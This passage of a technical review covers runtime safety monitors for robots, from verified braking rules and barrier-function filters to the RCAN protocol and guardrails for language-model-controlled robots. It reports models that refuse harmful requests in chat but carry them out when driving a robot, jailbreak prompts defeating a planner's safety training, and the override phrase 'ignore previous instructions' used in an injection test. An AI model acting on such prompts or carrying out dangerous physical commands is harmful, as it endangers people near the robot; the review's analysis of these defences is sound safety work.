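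The researchers also proved that a robot following the rules can make progress. For example, it can get through a crossing that another vehicle is using, provided the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed. This condition is needed because a vehicle parked in the crossing would block the robot whatever rules it followed.

### Generating the monitor from the proof

An engineer who programs such a rule by hand may make a mistake. Mitsch and colleagues instead used ModelPlex, which derives the monitor's conditions from the verified model through another automatic proof. The model would be too slow to run on a robot because it contains differential equations and leaves many choices open. ModelPlex reduces it to arithmetic comparisons between one set of readings and the next.

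For moving obstacles, the generated monitor accepts a decision only if the obstacle's measured speed is at most V and the robot does one of three things:

- It brakes fully.
- It stays at a standstill.
- It accelerates, with more distance to the obstacle than the rule requires and with steering that fits its speed.

Anything else triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping the robot or cutting its power. These conditions don't refer to any particular navigation program, so the same monitor can check every program that drives the robot. It could therefore serve as a protocol rule if all driving commands pass through it.

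A robot that could only brake or accelerate at full strength would be unpleasant for people nearby. A refined model lets the controller choose any acceleration within the robot's limits and computes the distance that choice requires. With a person approaching at 1 metre per second, the robot in the example may hold a constant speed if it has more than 0.95 metres of clearance, but it needs 1.06 metres to accelerate fully.

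The proofs took little manual work. For passive safety, the researchers wrote 12 lines of hints, and KeYmaera X filled in about 52,000 proof steps in under five minutes.

### Adjusting a command instead of switching controllers

Switching suddenly to full braking wears out actuators and is uncomfortable for passengers. If the monitor returns control too soon, the robot may jerk back and forth between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative, a filter that changes a command only as much as safety requires.

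The filter uses a control barrier function, a formula h whose value is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. One of their examples is a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its acceleration u can be anything from −1 to 1 metre per second squared. At a speed of v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so if D is its distance from the wall, a suitable function is

h = 2D − v²

As the vehicle drives, h changes at the rate −2v(1 + u). The filter allows h to fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. A simple choice is to limit the rate of fall to the current value of h:

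2v(1 + u) ≤ h, or u ≤ h/(2v) − 1

With this limit, h can approach zero but never become negative. At 1 metre per second, the filter would allow the following accelerations:

| Distance to the wall | Greatest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 metres | 1 (no restriction) |
| 2 metres | 0.5 |
| 1.5 metres | 0 (constant speed) |
| 1 metre | −0.5 |
| 0.5 metres | −1 (full braking) |

If the controller's command is within the limit, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest allowed command. A switching monitor would not intervene until the vehicle was little more than half a metre from the wall, and would then brake fully. The filter intervenes from further away but more gently, and engineers can adjust when and how strongly it intervenes by choosing a different limit on how fast h may fall.

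The function h has to include the speed. If h were just the distance D, it would change at the rate −v whatever the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The limit also has to hold at every instant, so a filter that runs at intervals needs extra margin, as the braking rule does.

Finding h takes one line of algebra for a car and a wall, but it is the main difficulty for a machine with many joints. Engineers may find only a safe region much smaller than the real one, which makes the robot more cautious than necessary. The robot can instead simulate the fallback at every step, as the F-16 does. This avoids finding h for the whole region in advance, but long predictions are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

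### SOTER: 104 hours of simulated flight

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues) builds runtime assurance into a programming language for robots. The programmer specifies an untrusted controller, a fallback and a safe region, and the compiler generates the monitor.

The monitor and the fallback both run at regular intervals. The monitor switches to the fallback if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of the safe region within the next two intervals. Two intervals are needed because one may pass before the next check and another before the fallback runs. Control returns to the untrusted controller once no command could take the robot out of the safe region within two intervals.

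The team tried this on a drone that patrols a small city. They assumed that the obstacles were stationary and already on the map, that there was no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its own position was accurate within known bounds. Three separate monitors protected it:

- One checked the planned route for collisions. The researchers had deliberately put bugs in the route planner.
- One watched the flight between waypoints, where a standard autopilot tended to overshoot at speed.
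- One watched the battery. It made the drone land if two more intervals of the heaviest possible use might leave too little charge to land from the greatest height.

A flight past four waypoints took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 14 with the monitor, and 24 with the fallback alone. With the untrusted controller alone, the drone sometimes hit obstacles.

In a longer test, the simulated drone flew about 1,505 kilometres in 104 hours, with the untrusted controllers in charge more than 96% of the time. Desai and colleagues count 109 cases in which a fallback took over and avoided a potential failure. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched to the fallback in time, but the computer didn't run it soon enough.

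That is one crash for every three hours of flight. If the 34 crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, the fallback came too late in about 24% of emergencies. These crashes are consistent with SOTER's theorem, which assumes that the fallback runs at least once in every interval. The team used the timers of an ordinary operating system, which don't guarantee that. They believe a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they had not tested one. They also flew the software on a real drone, but the flight hours and crash counts all come from simulation.

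### Safe-ROS: a proof about a decision

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a verified monitor on a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear stores. They require the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The monitor is a small program, called an agent, that reads the laser scanner and sends a stop signal. A second program, between the navigation software and the wheels, normally forwards speed commands but replaces them with zero after a stop signal.

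The agent stores what it has been told or has concluded as "beliefs". A tool explored all the agent's possible behaviours and proved that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

This is much weaker than the requirement. "Eventually" sets no deadline, because the tool can't handle explicit times. The belief is also weak evidence of what the wheels are doing, because the agent adds it right after sending the stop signal, without measuring the robot's speed.

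The proof doesn't show that 5 centimetres is enough, either. With the brakes, acceleration and check interval from the earlier example, a robot would satisfy Mitsch and colleagues' rule at that distance only at speeds up to about 0.21 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it would need 41 centimetres.

A separate proof covers a model of the program that replaces the speed commands. The model is written in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but the robot runs a Python version. The two may differ in when they let the robot move again. Benjumea and colleagues describe the robot's program as forwarding commands again once stop signals no longer arrive, while their Dafny model keeps the robot stopped until a message cancels the stop.

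Despite these gaps, when the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way in the laboratory, it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. In simulation, the navigation software brought the robot too close to walls so often that they had to adjust its settings. They also warn that stopping doesn't always make a robot safe, because it may stop in a dangerous place.

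### LeanSafeHRC: proving the code that runs

*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. It is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The theorems are about the same definitions that run, so nobody has to prove that a separate program matches them.

The monitor takes in the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the force of any contact and an emergency signal. From these it computes one of four risk levels, each with its own response:

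| Risk level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The person is far enough away | Continue |
| Warning | The robot is too fast, or the person is fairly close | Slow down |
| Danger | The contact force is too high, or the person is very close | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Somebody has triggered the emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems. The monitor never chooses a response that its safety policy forbids for the current risk level. It lets the robot continue unrestricted only if the level is "safe". And it always chooses the mildest response that the policy permits. In seven test scenarios, the monitor gave the expected responses.

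These theorems follow almost directly from the definitions, since each risk level leads to a fixed response. They are mainly useful because Lean will reject the proof if a programmer later breaks one of these rules by mistake.

The theorems hold for any thresholds, including a stopping distance of zero, so they don't guarantee enough room to brake. Whoever sets up LeanSafeHRC has to choose a threshold that does. An engineer could calculate the distance with Mitsch and colleagues' rule, using the robot's top speed because the threshold doesn't change with speed. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

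### What the proofs assume

A proof about motion holds only if the sensors, the brakes and the computer perform at least as well as the model assumes. Mitsch and colleagues can include some errors in the model, as long as somebody knows how large they can get. For the robot with a person approaching at 1 metre per second, their formulas give the following distances. Each row after the first changes one assumption:

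| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Everything works as in the original example | 1.06 metres |
| The robot's position may be wrong by 10 centimetres | 1.16 metres |
| The robot may be 0.1 metres per second faster than measured | 1.18 metres |
| The brakes may work at only half strength | 1.91 metres |
| Checks may be 0.5 seconds apart | 2.44 metres |

Late checks and weak brakes matter far more here than small measurement errors. A robot designed for the worst case in every row would be safer, but it might not be able to pass anyone in a corridor. Engineers can also base a limit on statistics, such as a speed that 95% of pedestrians stay below, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that the robot is then safe only with some probability.

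A monitor can detect some cases in which the model no longer fits. ModelPlex can generate one that compares each new measurement with the previous one and checks whether the model allows the change. If the model predicts that braking will reduce the speed by 0.2 metres per second between checks and it falls by only 0.1, the monitor detects the mismatch without having to identify the cause, which could be worn brakes, a wet floor or a faulty speed sensor.

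By then it may be too late to prevent a collision. Suppose the robot from the first example is 0.41 metres from a wall, and its brakes have worn to half their strength without anyone noticing. It accelerates until the next check, as the rule permits, and then brakes. A tenth of a second later, the monitor detects that the robot is slowing too little. But the monitor's only response is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so it hits the wall at nearly 0.8 metres per second.

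Mitsch and colleagues say that their monitors trigger the fail-safe action early enough for the robot to stop. That can be true only if the action still works as the model assumes. A site could reduce the risk by having the robot test its brakes regularly in an open area, where weak braking would do no harm.

A person can also break the assumptions by running at the robot at 3 metres per second. The monitor can detect that this exceeds the assumed limit of 1 metre per second, but the robot can take 0.65 seconds to stop. In that time the person may cover almost 2 metres, and the rule allowed for only 0.65 metres. If the scanner doesn't detect a glass door, the monitor can't detect the error, because every measurement agrees with the model until the robot hits the glass.

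## RCAN: safety rules written into a protocol for AI-driven robots

A proof about braking distance doesn't cover who may command a robot or what an AI model may make it do. RCAN, a small open specification for commanding robots run by AI models, addresses both with rules for handling messages. Its central claim, made in *Physical AI Safety. At the protocol layer*, is that safety is "a protocol constraint, not an application concern".

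Craig Merry designs and maintains the RCAN specification, according to *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026). Merry also wrote the reference runtime, OpenCastor, which receives RCAN messages and drives the motors. OpenCastor connects language models such as Gemini and Claude to Raspberry Pi robots, LEGO machines and small arms, according to its *The Universal Runtime for Embodied AI*. Anyone may implement RCAN. Merry wants an independent body, the Robot Registry Foundation, to govern it eventually, but the foundation is still "in formation" and looking for co-founders.

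RCAN shows little sign of use so far. *The Open Standard for Robot Safety* reports one robot in RCAN's public registry, although a robot can use RCAN without registering. The published hardware tests come from Merry's own robot, Bob.

The specification changes quickly. The text of version 1.2 dates from early March 2026, version 3.2 followed in April, and the newest is RCAN 3.2.2. The safety rules have been steadier. RCAN's *§6 Safety Invariants* lists seven, in the same words as version 1.2:

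1. Local safety always wins. No remote command can bypass the robot's own safety checks or its emergency stop.
2. If the network fails, the robot makes a safe stop within one "latency budget", a time set in its configuration.
3. The robot logs every command and configuration change, with the sender, the time and the outcome.
4. The robot limits how many commands each sender may issue.
5. Control sessions expire unless the sender renews them.
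6. Safety messages go ahead of all others.
7. The robot scans written instructions for prompt injection, which is text designed to make an AI model disregard its instructions, before a model reads them.

The table of roles in RCAN version 1.2 gives the highest role, the creator, permission for a "safety override", even though these rules are supposed to bind everyone.

### One command, eight steps

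Suppose a worker types "Put the cup on the shelf" to a robot arm. The arm's owner has set a minimum confidence of 0.90 for arm movements and requires human approval for them, as in one of RCAN's sample configurations. The runtime then works through eight steps:

1. **Token.** The runtime checks the worker's access token, including its signature and expiry time.
2. **Role.** The roles are guest, user, leasee, owner and creator. The worker is a user, the lowest role that may move a robot.
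3. **Rate limit.** A user may send 100 commands a minute, and the runtime drops any beyond that.
4. **Injection scan.** The runtime searches the sentence for known attack patterns.
5. **Confidence gate.** The AI model has proposed a movement and reported a confidence of 0.93, so the movement passes.
6. **Human gate.** The runtime holds the movement and asks for approval, which only an owner or creator can give.
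7. **Log.** The runtime records the command.
8. **Dispatch.** The driver receives the command and the arm moves.

The model must run between steps 4 and 5, because the scan has to come before the model reads the text and the confidence gate needs the model's answer. This order is sensible because a stranger's text never reaches the model.

None of the eight steps checks whether somebody's hand is next to the shelf. OpenCastor leaves that to a separate "reactive layer", which RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* describes as checking the robot's current state before the model runs. In a sample log record in RCAN's *§16 AI Accountability*, the model took 1.24 seconds to answer. A robot driving at 1 metre per second would cover more than a metre in that time, and waiting for human approval could take another 30 seconds. The runtime therefore has to check again just before the robot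 moves. Version 1.2 recommends such a check for robots with depth cameras but doesn't require it.

A good reason to put safety checks in the protocol is that every command must then pass through them, so an application can't leave them out as it could its own filter. RCAN gives a different reason, which is that a filter on a model's output may pass a command aimed at the wrong motor. This reason is weaker because RCAN's confidence gate also examines a finished command, and it would pass the same mistake if the model had reported high confidence.

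RCAN can't provide that complete mediation by itself. Its documentation describes it as a specification that "does not enforce". A program called robot-md-gateway, or a runtime that contains it, such as OpenCastor, has to enforce the rules. The gateway is supposed to be the only path to the motors. OpenCastor's *Safety & Protocol 66* states that "no safety claim attaches to" a robot without it.

### What a message layer can establish

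The seven invariants differ in how much a runtime can check from messages and its own clock:

| Invariant | What the runtime can check | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | That a record exists before dispatch | Whether the robot did what the record describes |
| Rate limits | How many commands a sender has issued | Whether a single command is dangerous |
| Session expiry | Whether the sender's authority is still valid | Whether the sender is watching the robot |
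| Safety messages first | Which waiting message it handles next | How long the message took to arrive |
| Instruction scan | Whether the text contains a known pattern | Whether the text is harmless |
| Safe stop on network loss | How long ago the last heartbeat arrived | Whether the motors stop |
| Local safety wins | That no remote command lifts an emergency stop | Whether the sensors detect a person and the brakes hold |

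The first five mostly concern order, authority, expiry and logging, which a message layer handles well. The last two depend on sensors and brakes, which are outside RCAN's scope.

The RCAN paper sorts the functions differently, by whether a failure would make a dangerous movement more likely. It lists the safe stop, local safety, priority for safety messages and the human gate as functions whose failure would, and the role checks and the audit log as functions whose failure would not. The functions RCAN can guarantee most easily, the role checks and the audit log, are therefore the ones that least protect a person standing next to the robot.

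The RCAN paper rightly concludes that RCAN "does not, by itself, constitute a safety-rated system". It lacks the approved devices that certified factory networks rely on, so an integrator seeking certification has to add validated safety hardware. For hazards that require SIL 2 or 3, the software stop must not be the only protection. Nobody has independently certified OpenCastor.

### A log that its owner can rewrite

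The audit log is a chain. Each record carries a message authentication code computed from the record, the previous code and a secret key:

hₙ = HMAC(key, recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

HMAC is a standard formula for such codes. If someone alters record 40, its code no longer matches, and neither does any later one.

RCAN overstates the protection when it claims that this exposes a change by any party, "including the operator". An operator who has the key can alter record 40 and recompute every code after it. So can anyone able to verify the log, since verification uses the same key. Deleting the most recent records also leaves a shorter chain that still matches.

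RCAN also signs with the robot's private key, producing digital signatures that an outsider can verify but not forge. These don't help against somebody who controls the robot and therefore has both keys. In that case, an investigator needs a copy of a recent code that someone else stored before the incident.

The chain is still useful after an accident. According to RCAN, investigators often can't establish which command arrived, who authorised it or which AI model produced it. RCAN's records include all three. But the runtime writes the record before it dispatches the command, so the outcome "ok" shows only that the command passed the checks and doesn't confirm that the arm reached the shelf.

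### Three timers

RCAN sets a deadline of one latency budget for the safe stop on network loss, but the same section suggests a heartbeat timeout of two latency budgets before the stop begins. A developer who follows this suggestion therefore breaks the invariant.

The sample configuration in version 1.2 lists the budget among the AI model's settings and sets it to 3 seconds. If the budget is also the time allowed for the model to answer, a robot with a slower model may drive longer without a network.

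A separate watchdog covers the AI model. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* sets its default at 10 seconds, recommends at most 30, and gives a sample speed limit of 1 metre per second. If the last command was to keep driving, the robot covers these distances before it starts to stop:

| Event | Time | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Network loss, with the deadline in the invariant | 3 seconds | 3 metres |
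| Network loss, with the suggested heartbeat timeout | 6 seconds | 6 metres |
| AI model silent, default watchdog | 10 seconds | 10 metres |
| AI model silent, longest recommended watchdog | 30 seconds | 30 metres |

The robot's own obstacle detection should still work during this time, so whether it stops before a collision depends largely on the distance at which it reacts. The sample configuration triggers an emergency stop when an obstacle is 0.3 metres away. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. That leaves 0.05 metres, or 50 milliseconds, to detect the obstacle and start braking.

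The camera in the version 1.2 sample takes 30 pictures a second, so waiting for the next picture can take up to 33 of those milliseconds. RCAN's *§23 Safety Benchmark Protocol* then allows the emergency-stop software up to 100 milliseconds. Even with no camera delay, a robot that took the full 100 milliseconds would hit the obstacle at about 0.45 metres per second. Raising the trigger distance to 0.4 metres would allow for both delays if the obstacle is stationary.

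RCAN is also inconsistent about who may restart the robot after the watchdog has stopped it. *Safety Conformance* first describes the AI model reconnecting and clearing the stop itself. A few lines later it requires an authenticated operator to clear it, and elsewhere it forbids the AI from changing the emergency-stop state. The operator requirement must be the intended rule, since a model that could clear its own stop might crash, restart and resume driving before anyone has checked the robot.

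### The model's word for it

A confidence gate compares a command's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1, with a threshold for that type of action. The score may come from the model or from the software around it. As a precaution, a command with no score fails the check.

A confidence gate blocks an action only when the model reports confidence below the threshold, so it misses errors reported with high confidence. The RCAN Working Group's *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (2026) acknowledges that models can be miscalibrated, meaning that their reported confidence doesn't match how often they are right, and offers the minimum threshold as the remedy. But if a model reports 0.95 for every grasp and drops the object three times in ten, a gate set at 0.90 would block none of its grasps.

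An operator could make the number meaningful by comparing it with how often the robot actually succeeds, which the audit log alone doesn't show.

One risky sample setting applies a confidence threshold of 0.50 to emergency stops, so the runtime would reject a stop that the model proposed with a confidence of 0.4. Emergency stops shouldn't have to pass a confidence gate, because a needless stop usually wastes only a few seconds, while someone may lose a hand if a necessary one is missed.

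The human gate is stronger because the AI can't approve its own request. RCAN's safety overview claims that nothing can dispatch a gated action without a signed approval. But the specification lets the owner choose what happens if nobody answers in time, and one of the two choices is "allow", which lets the command go ahead with a note in the log. The confidence gate also has an "allow" setting. RCAN's own guidance for safety engineers contradicts this by requiring confirmation before an action proceeds.

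Both gates are also optional. RCAN's *EU AI Act Compliance Mapping* states that the protocol "enforces whatever gate configuration is declared", so a robot has no gates if its owner declares none. The gates would be closer to invariants if RCAN removed the "allow" settings for commands that move the robot and required human approval for some actions by default.

The instruction scan guards against deliberate manipulation, but it too recognises only some cases, because an attacker can rephrase a sentence to avoid the known patterns. An innocent sentence can also lead a model to produce a dangerous plan, and only a check on the plan's meaning could catch that.

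### What a robot reports about itself

An RCAN robot publishes a safety manifest, a short document that any operator or fleet can request. The manifest lists the active invariants, the robot's safety hardware and its speed limit, and shows whether its clock is synchronised.

The most useful part covers hardware, with entries for a physical stop button, a separate watchdog chip, sensors that detect people and the safety integrity level. Developers are supposed to fill these in truthfully. In RCAN's example, the robot Bob has a safety level of "none", so an operator who reads the entry knows not to let people rely on Bob's software to stop it. Few of the other protocols in this report show an operator so directly what a robot lacks.

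The part about invariants is less informative. It lists five rules, three of which are among the specification's seven: local safety, priority for safety messages and the audit log. It also makes two good additions, that an emergency stop lasts until an operator clears it and that the AI can't override safety. But it leaves out the safe stop on network loss, rate limits, session expiry and the instruction scan. A robot could therefore report that all five invariants are active and still keep driving after its network fails.

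The entry for local safety also can't distinguish safe robots from unsafe ones, because every valid configuration must set it to "true". OpenCastor's own minimal sample configuration leaves out the safety settings, even though RCAN's rules say that validation should reject such a file.

In RCAN's safety documentation, "Protocol 66" means this manifest scheme. In OpenCastor's, it means a rule that an incoming command cancels background work within 100 milliseconds, and elsewhere it means the whole mandatory safety layer. Merry puts OpenCastor's conformance with Protocol 66 at 94% but doesn't name the requirements it misses. The figure is therefore of little use for judging safety, because the emergency stop could be among them.

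### Nineteen tests and several badges

RCAN's *Conformance Test Suite v1.2* contains 19 tests in three levels. Each test consists of an input and the expected result. For example, a robot in an emergency stop must reject a command, and a robot that stops receiving heartbeats must enter its safe-stop state. A supplied program can run the first level, which covers addresses, roles and message formats, against a working robot. Developers have to write their own program to run the other two levels, which include all the safety tests.

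The tests don't cover three of the invariants (rate limits, session expiry and priority for safety messages) and cover some others only thinly. The network-loss test checks for a change of state and a log entry, but it sets no deadline and doesn't measure whether the wheels have stopped. The injection test uses the phrase "ignore previous instructions", so a scanner that recognised only those three words would pass.

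A robot that passes can display a badge for its level. Developers assert conformance to a level themselves, and RCAN states that "conformance is not certification". A "Verified" badge requires independent verification by the Robot Registry Foundation. A robot can also earn a "Protocol 66" badge for publishing a manifest, even if the manifest reports no safety hardware.

Later versions added level 4, which checks the origin of the robot's software, and level 5, which adds signatures that should withstand quantum computers. *Closing 17 RCAN v2.2 compliance gaps in one sprint* (Merry, 2026) reports that an audit found 17 places where the software fell short of the specification, and that Bob reached level 5, then the highest, after the repairs. Neither level tests whether the robot stops in time, so Bob can reach level 5 without safety-rated hardware.

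RCAN's benchmark is meant to supply timings, but it has the same limitation. By default it calls the safety software 20 times with made-up inputs and no robot attached. Only the emergency-stop test can run on a real robot, and it measures the time until the software confirms a halt. A path passes if its 95th-percentile time is within the limit, so it could pass even if one run in 20 was far too slow. Rare delays like that caused the simulated drone crashes reported by Desai and colleagues. RCAN lists its performance measurements as "in progress", and the timings printed with the benchmark format are only examples.

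A sister project, ROBOT.md, tested the gateway on real hardware, Bob's six-jointed arm, and signed off five checks. The gateway refused attempts to bypass it, rejected replayed commands and handled commands within the time allowed. The other two checks concerned how accurately the arm moved. The bypass test matters most because the scheme depends on complete mediation. OpenCastor connects to this type of arm over USB, so any program that could open the same port might command the motors directly.

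The testers did not sign off on the two tests most relevant to the safety of people nearby. They couldn't test whether an emergency stop takes effect within 100 milliseconds, because Bob has no physical stop button. They marked the other test, which checks that Bob stops within 3.5 seconds of losing its network connection, as not applicable because Bob uses only Wi-Fi and has no cable to unplug. ROBOT.md labels the whole case study provisional, which is fair. But the reason for skipping the network test is poor, since a robot on Wi-Fi is especially likely to lose its connection, and the testers could have switched off the router.

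## Robots planned by language models: checking commands whose danger depends on context

Suppose a language model controls a robot arm and orders it to move the gripper to a point x at 0.2 metres per second. The speed is low and nothing is in the way, so the command satisfies every limit on speed and distance. But if the gripper is holding a tilted cup of water and x is above a power socket, the arm will pour water into the socket.

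*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an arm carries water over a laptop. The arm touches nothing, so a planner that checks only for collisions would treat the path as safe. A shelf between the cup and the laptop would make the same path less risky. Rules about distance can also fail in other ways. In an example from *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a robot moving a lamp keeps its arm well clear of a pitcher, but the lamp's cord drags the pitcher along.

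A rule for the cup is easy to write in the notation used for ROS 2 actions:

G(carrying_liquid ⇒ ¬above_electronics)

A monitor could enforce this if it knew whether the cup was full and which objects were electronic. Those facts have to come from camera images, and somebody has to think of the rule beforehand. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, consider it infeasible to list all such rules. A robot shouldn't hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, for instance, and it may switch off a building's electricity only during scheduled maintenance. Some rules depend on what the user means. Somebody who asks a robot to clean the kitchen expects it not to mix bleach and ammonia, but is unlikely to say so.

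Language models know many of these rules but often don't apply them when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they commanded the gripper's position. The most common failure was misidentifying the object. In other cases, the model named the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen, or it recognised the danger and carried on. These failures are a reason to add a guardrail, which separately checks what the model proposes before the robot acts.

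### Task safety contracts

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, describe a guardrail called SafeGate. One of their sample commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". SafeGate handles a command in six stages:

1. **Hazard analysis.** A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It also lists important facts that are missing, such as the daughter's age.
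2. **Matching.** The system links each hazard to a template from a library that people have written. The template contains conditions that prevent the hazard.
3. **Decision.** Fixed rules authorise the command, reject it or defer it. They reject it if a severe hazard can't be prevented, and defer it if a critical fact is missing or no template fits.
4. **Contract.** The system fills in the templates with the objects and people in the scene.
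5. **Plan check.** A program steps through the proposed plan on paper, tracking facts such as what the robot is holding, and tests every state against the contract.
6. **Monitoring.** A runtime monitor applies the contract while the robot works.

The contract contains invariants, guards and abort conditions. An invariant might be that the coffee cup has its lid on. A guard must hold before a particular action. For example, the robot might have to find a table within the daughter's reach before it lets go of the cup. An abort condition is a danger that requires the robot to stop at once, such as a toddler within half a metre of the cup.

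The monitor checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation puts it into a halt state, in which it rejects every later action the planner proposes, even one that would make things safer, such as putting the coffee down. Because the monitor checks only between actions, it could miss a toddler who runs up during a ten-second drive until the drive is over.

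Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate's first three stages on 230 written commands. An unchecked planner would attempt every command, so they compared SafeGate with other checks, including SELP, an earlier system that tests plans against logical constraints, and RoboGuard, which is described below.

| System | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) | Safe commands accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
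| GPT-4o with its own prompt | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its own prompt | 0 | 10 |
| SELP | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

SafeGate failed to accept six safe tasks, far fewer than either language model working alone. It did worse on the remaining commands, which were ambiguous and should have prompted a request for more information. SafeGate asked for it in only 28% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. The table's figure of zero unsafe commands accepted is also less certain than it looks, because a system that accepted 3% of unsafe commands would have about a 5% chance of accepting none in 100.

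The team then ran 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, and SafeGate blocked them all, but a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. The contracts and the runtime monitor have the least evidence to support them. Obi and colleagues tried them on a real robot and found them useful, but report no failure rates or delays.

### RoboGuard: turning general rules into formulas

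*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts with a few general rules, such as "avoid potentially hazardous areas". As the robot explores, it builds a map of places and objects. A second language model, which is not given the user's request, uses the map to turn each rule into temporal-logic formulas about the robot's possible actions.

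Suppose the map contains two regions, and there is a chemical spill in the second. The general rule then becomes:

G ¬goto(region_2)

If the planner proposes going to region 1 and then region 2, an ordinary program converts the formula into a small state machine and feeds it the plan one step at a time. The second step violates the formula, so the program replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the formula. Ravichandran and colleagues say the result follows the original plan as closely as safety allows, but their published algorithm either passes the whole plan or falls back on the safety formula.

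RoboGuard was tested with a planner based on GPT-4o and seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a bystander. Ten wordings of each, in three types of simulated environment, gave 210 runs per condition. With prompts designed to defeat the planner's own safety training, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to 2.3%. For plainly worded requests, the share fell only from 1.3% to 0.2%, because the planner already refused nearly all of them. RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks.

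On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and again allowed every safe task. Each check takes one model query and about 4,300 tokens. The team measured this overhead in tokens instead of seconds, so we can't tell from it how long the robot has to wait.

### What is proved and what is only measured

RoboGuard comes with a theorem, which states that the plan it returns always satisfies the safety formulas, whatever the planner proposed. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that the robot's safety still depends on whether the formulas match what its designer means by safe. Keeping the robot away from danger requires four things to be true:

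| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The plan satisfies the formulas | Proved |
| The formulas capture the danger | Measured in tests |
| The map matches the real scene | Assumed |
| The robot moves as the plan describes | Assumed |

The failures in their tests came from the second row. In some runs, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model did not reason in writing before producing the formulas.

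Obi and colleagues found that RoboGuard accepted 39 of 100 unsafe commands. Their comparison may be unfair to RoboGuard, which checks plans against a map, because they gave it commands with a written description of the scene. Either way, the theorem still holds, because it is about formulas. The failure rate can be 2% or 39%, depending on the hazards and how well the model recognises them.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system that makes it possible to see where such failures come from. A model writes rules directly from camera images, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. Other software locates the sign and marks off that area, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out.

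CORE behaved correctly in 57 of 60 simulated runs. A missing rule caused two failures, and an error in locating objects caused the third. With a real Spot robot, it succeeded in 26 of 30 runs. An overcautious rule caused one failure, and the other three came from objects that the software misplaced or failed to recognise. The barrier function, which has a mathematical guarantee, never failed. A filter that used the same mathematics but only avoided obstacles stopped none of the unsafe runs.

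CORE also guarantees that, for the whole system, at least 90% of trips will stay clear of unsafe areas, but only if the model detects hazards as reliably as it did on a set of 100 test images. The model can also be too slow, because it takes about 4 seconds to produce rules from an image. In both simulated runs with a missing rule, the model produced the right rule too late.

### LEASH: a gate before every action

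Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, do without formulas. They use a decision model, a fast AI model that answers a set question with a score. It looks at the current camera images and gives each proposal a safety score between 0 and 1. The proposal goes ahead only if the score is above a threshold. The check happens at three gates:

- **The task gate** reviews the user's instruction and can end the task.
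- **The action gate** reviews each action before it starts. If it refuses, the planner has to propose something else.
- **The commit gate** pauses the robot before an irreversible step, such as opening the gripper or pouring, and checks the scene again.

The planner and the gates all read the same 13-rule policy. One rule forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry.

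In one test, the user asks the robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, and a laptop sits between the two. The task gate approves the request. The planner proposes a route over the laptop, the action gate rejects it, and the planner then finds a route around the laptop. The commit gate checks that the cup is above the coaster before the gripper opens.

The commit gate has a threshold of 0.3, while the other two use 0.5, so it is easier to pass even though it guards irreversible steps. It also covers only gripper opening and pouring, so other dangers that arise during a long action go unchecked. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* found in 1,000 simulated trials that filters acting only before execution detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while a monitor that kept running detected 61%.

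Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. The tasks test whether a robot refuses harmful requests, finds safe routes, reacts to sudden events, ignores instructions planted in the scene and remembers earlier warnings. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. A run can count as harmful even if nothing breaks, such as when the robot carries a knife over somebody's hand.

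They used six models released in September 2026. Each simulated task ran three times and each real one once. The table shows results without and with LEASH:

| Model | Harmful runs, simulation | Safe successes, simulation | Harmful runs, real arm (of 13) | Safe successes, real arm (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
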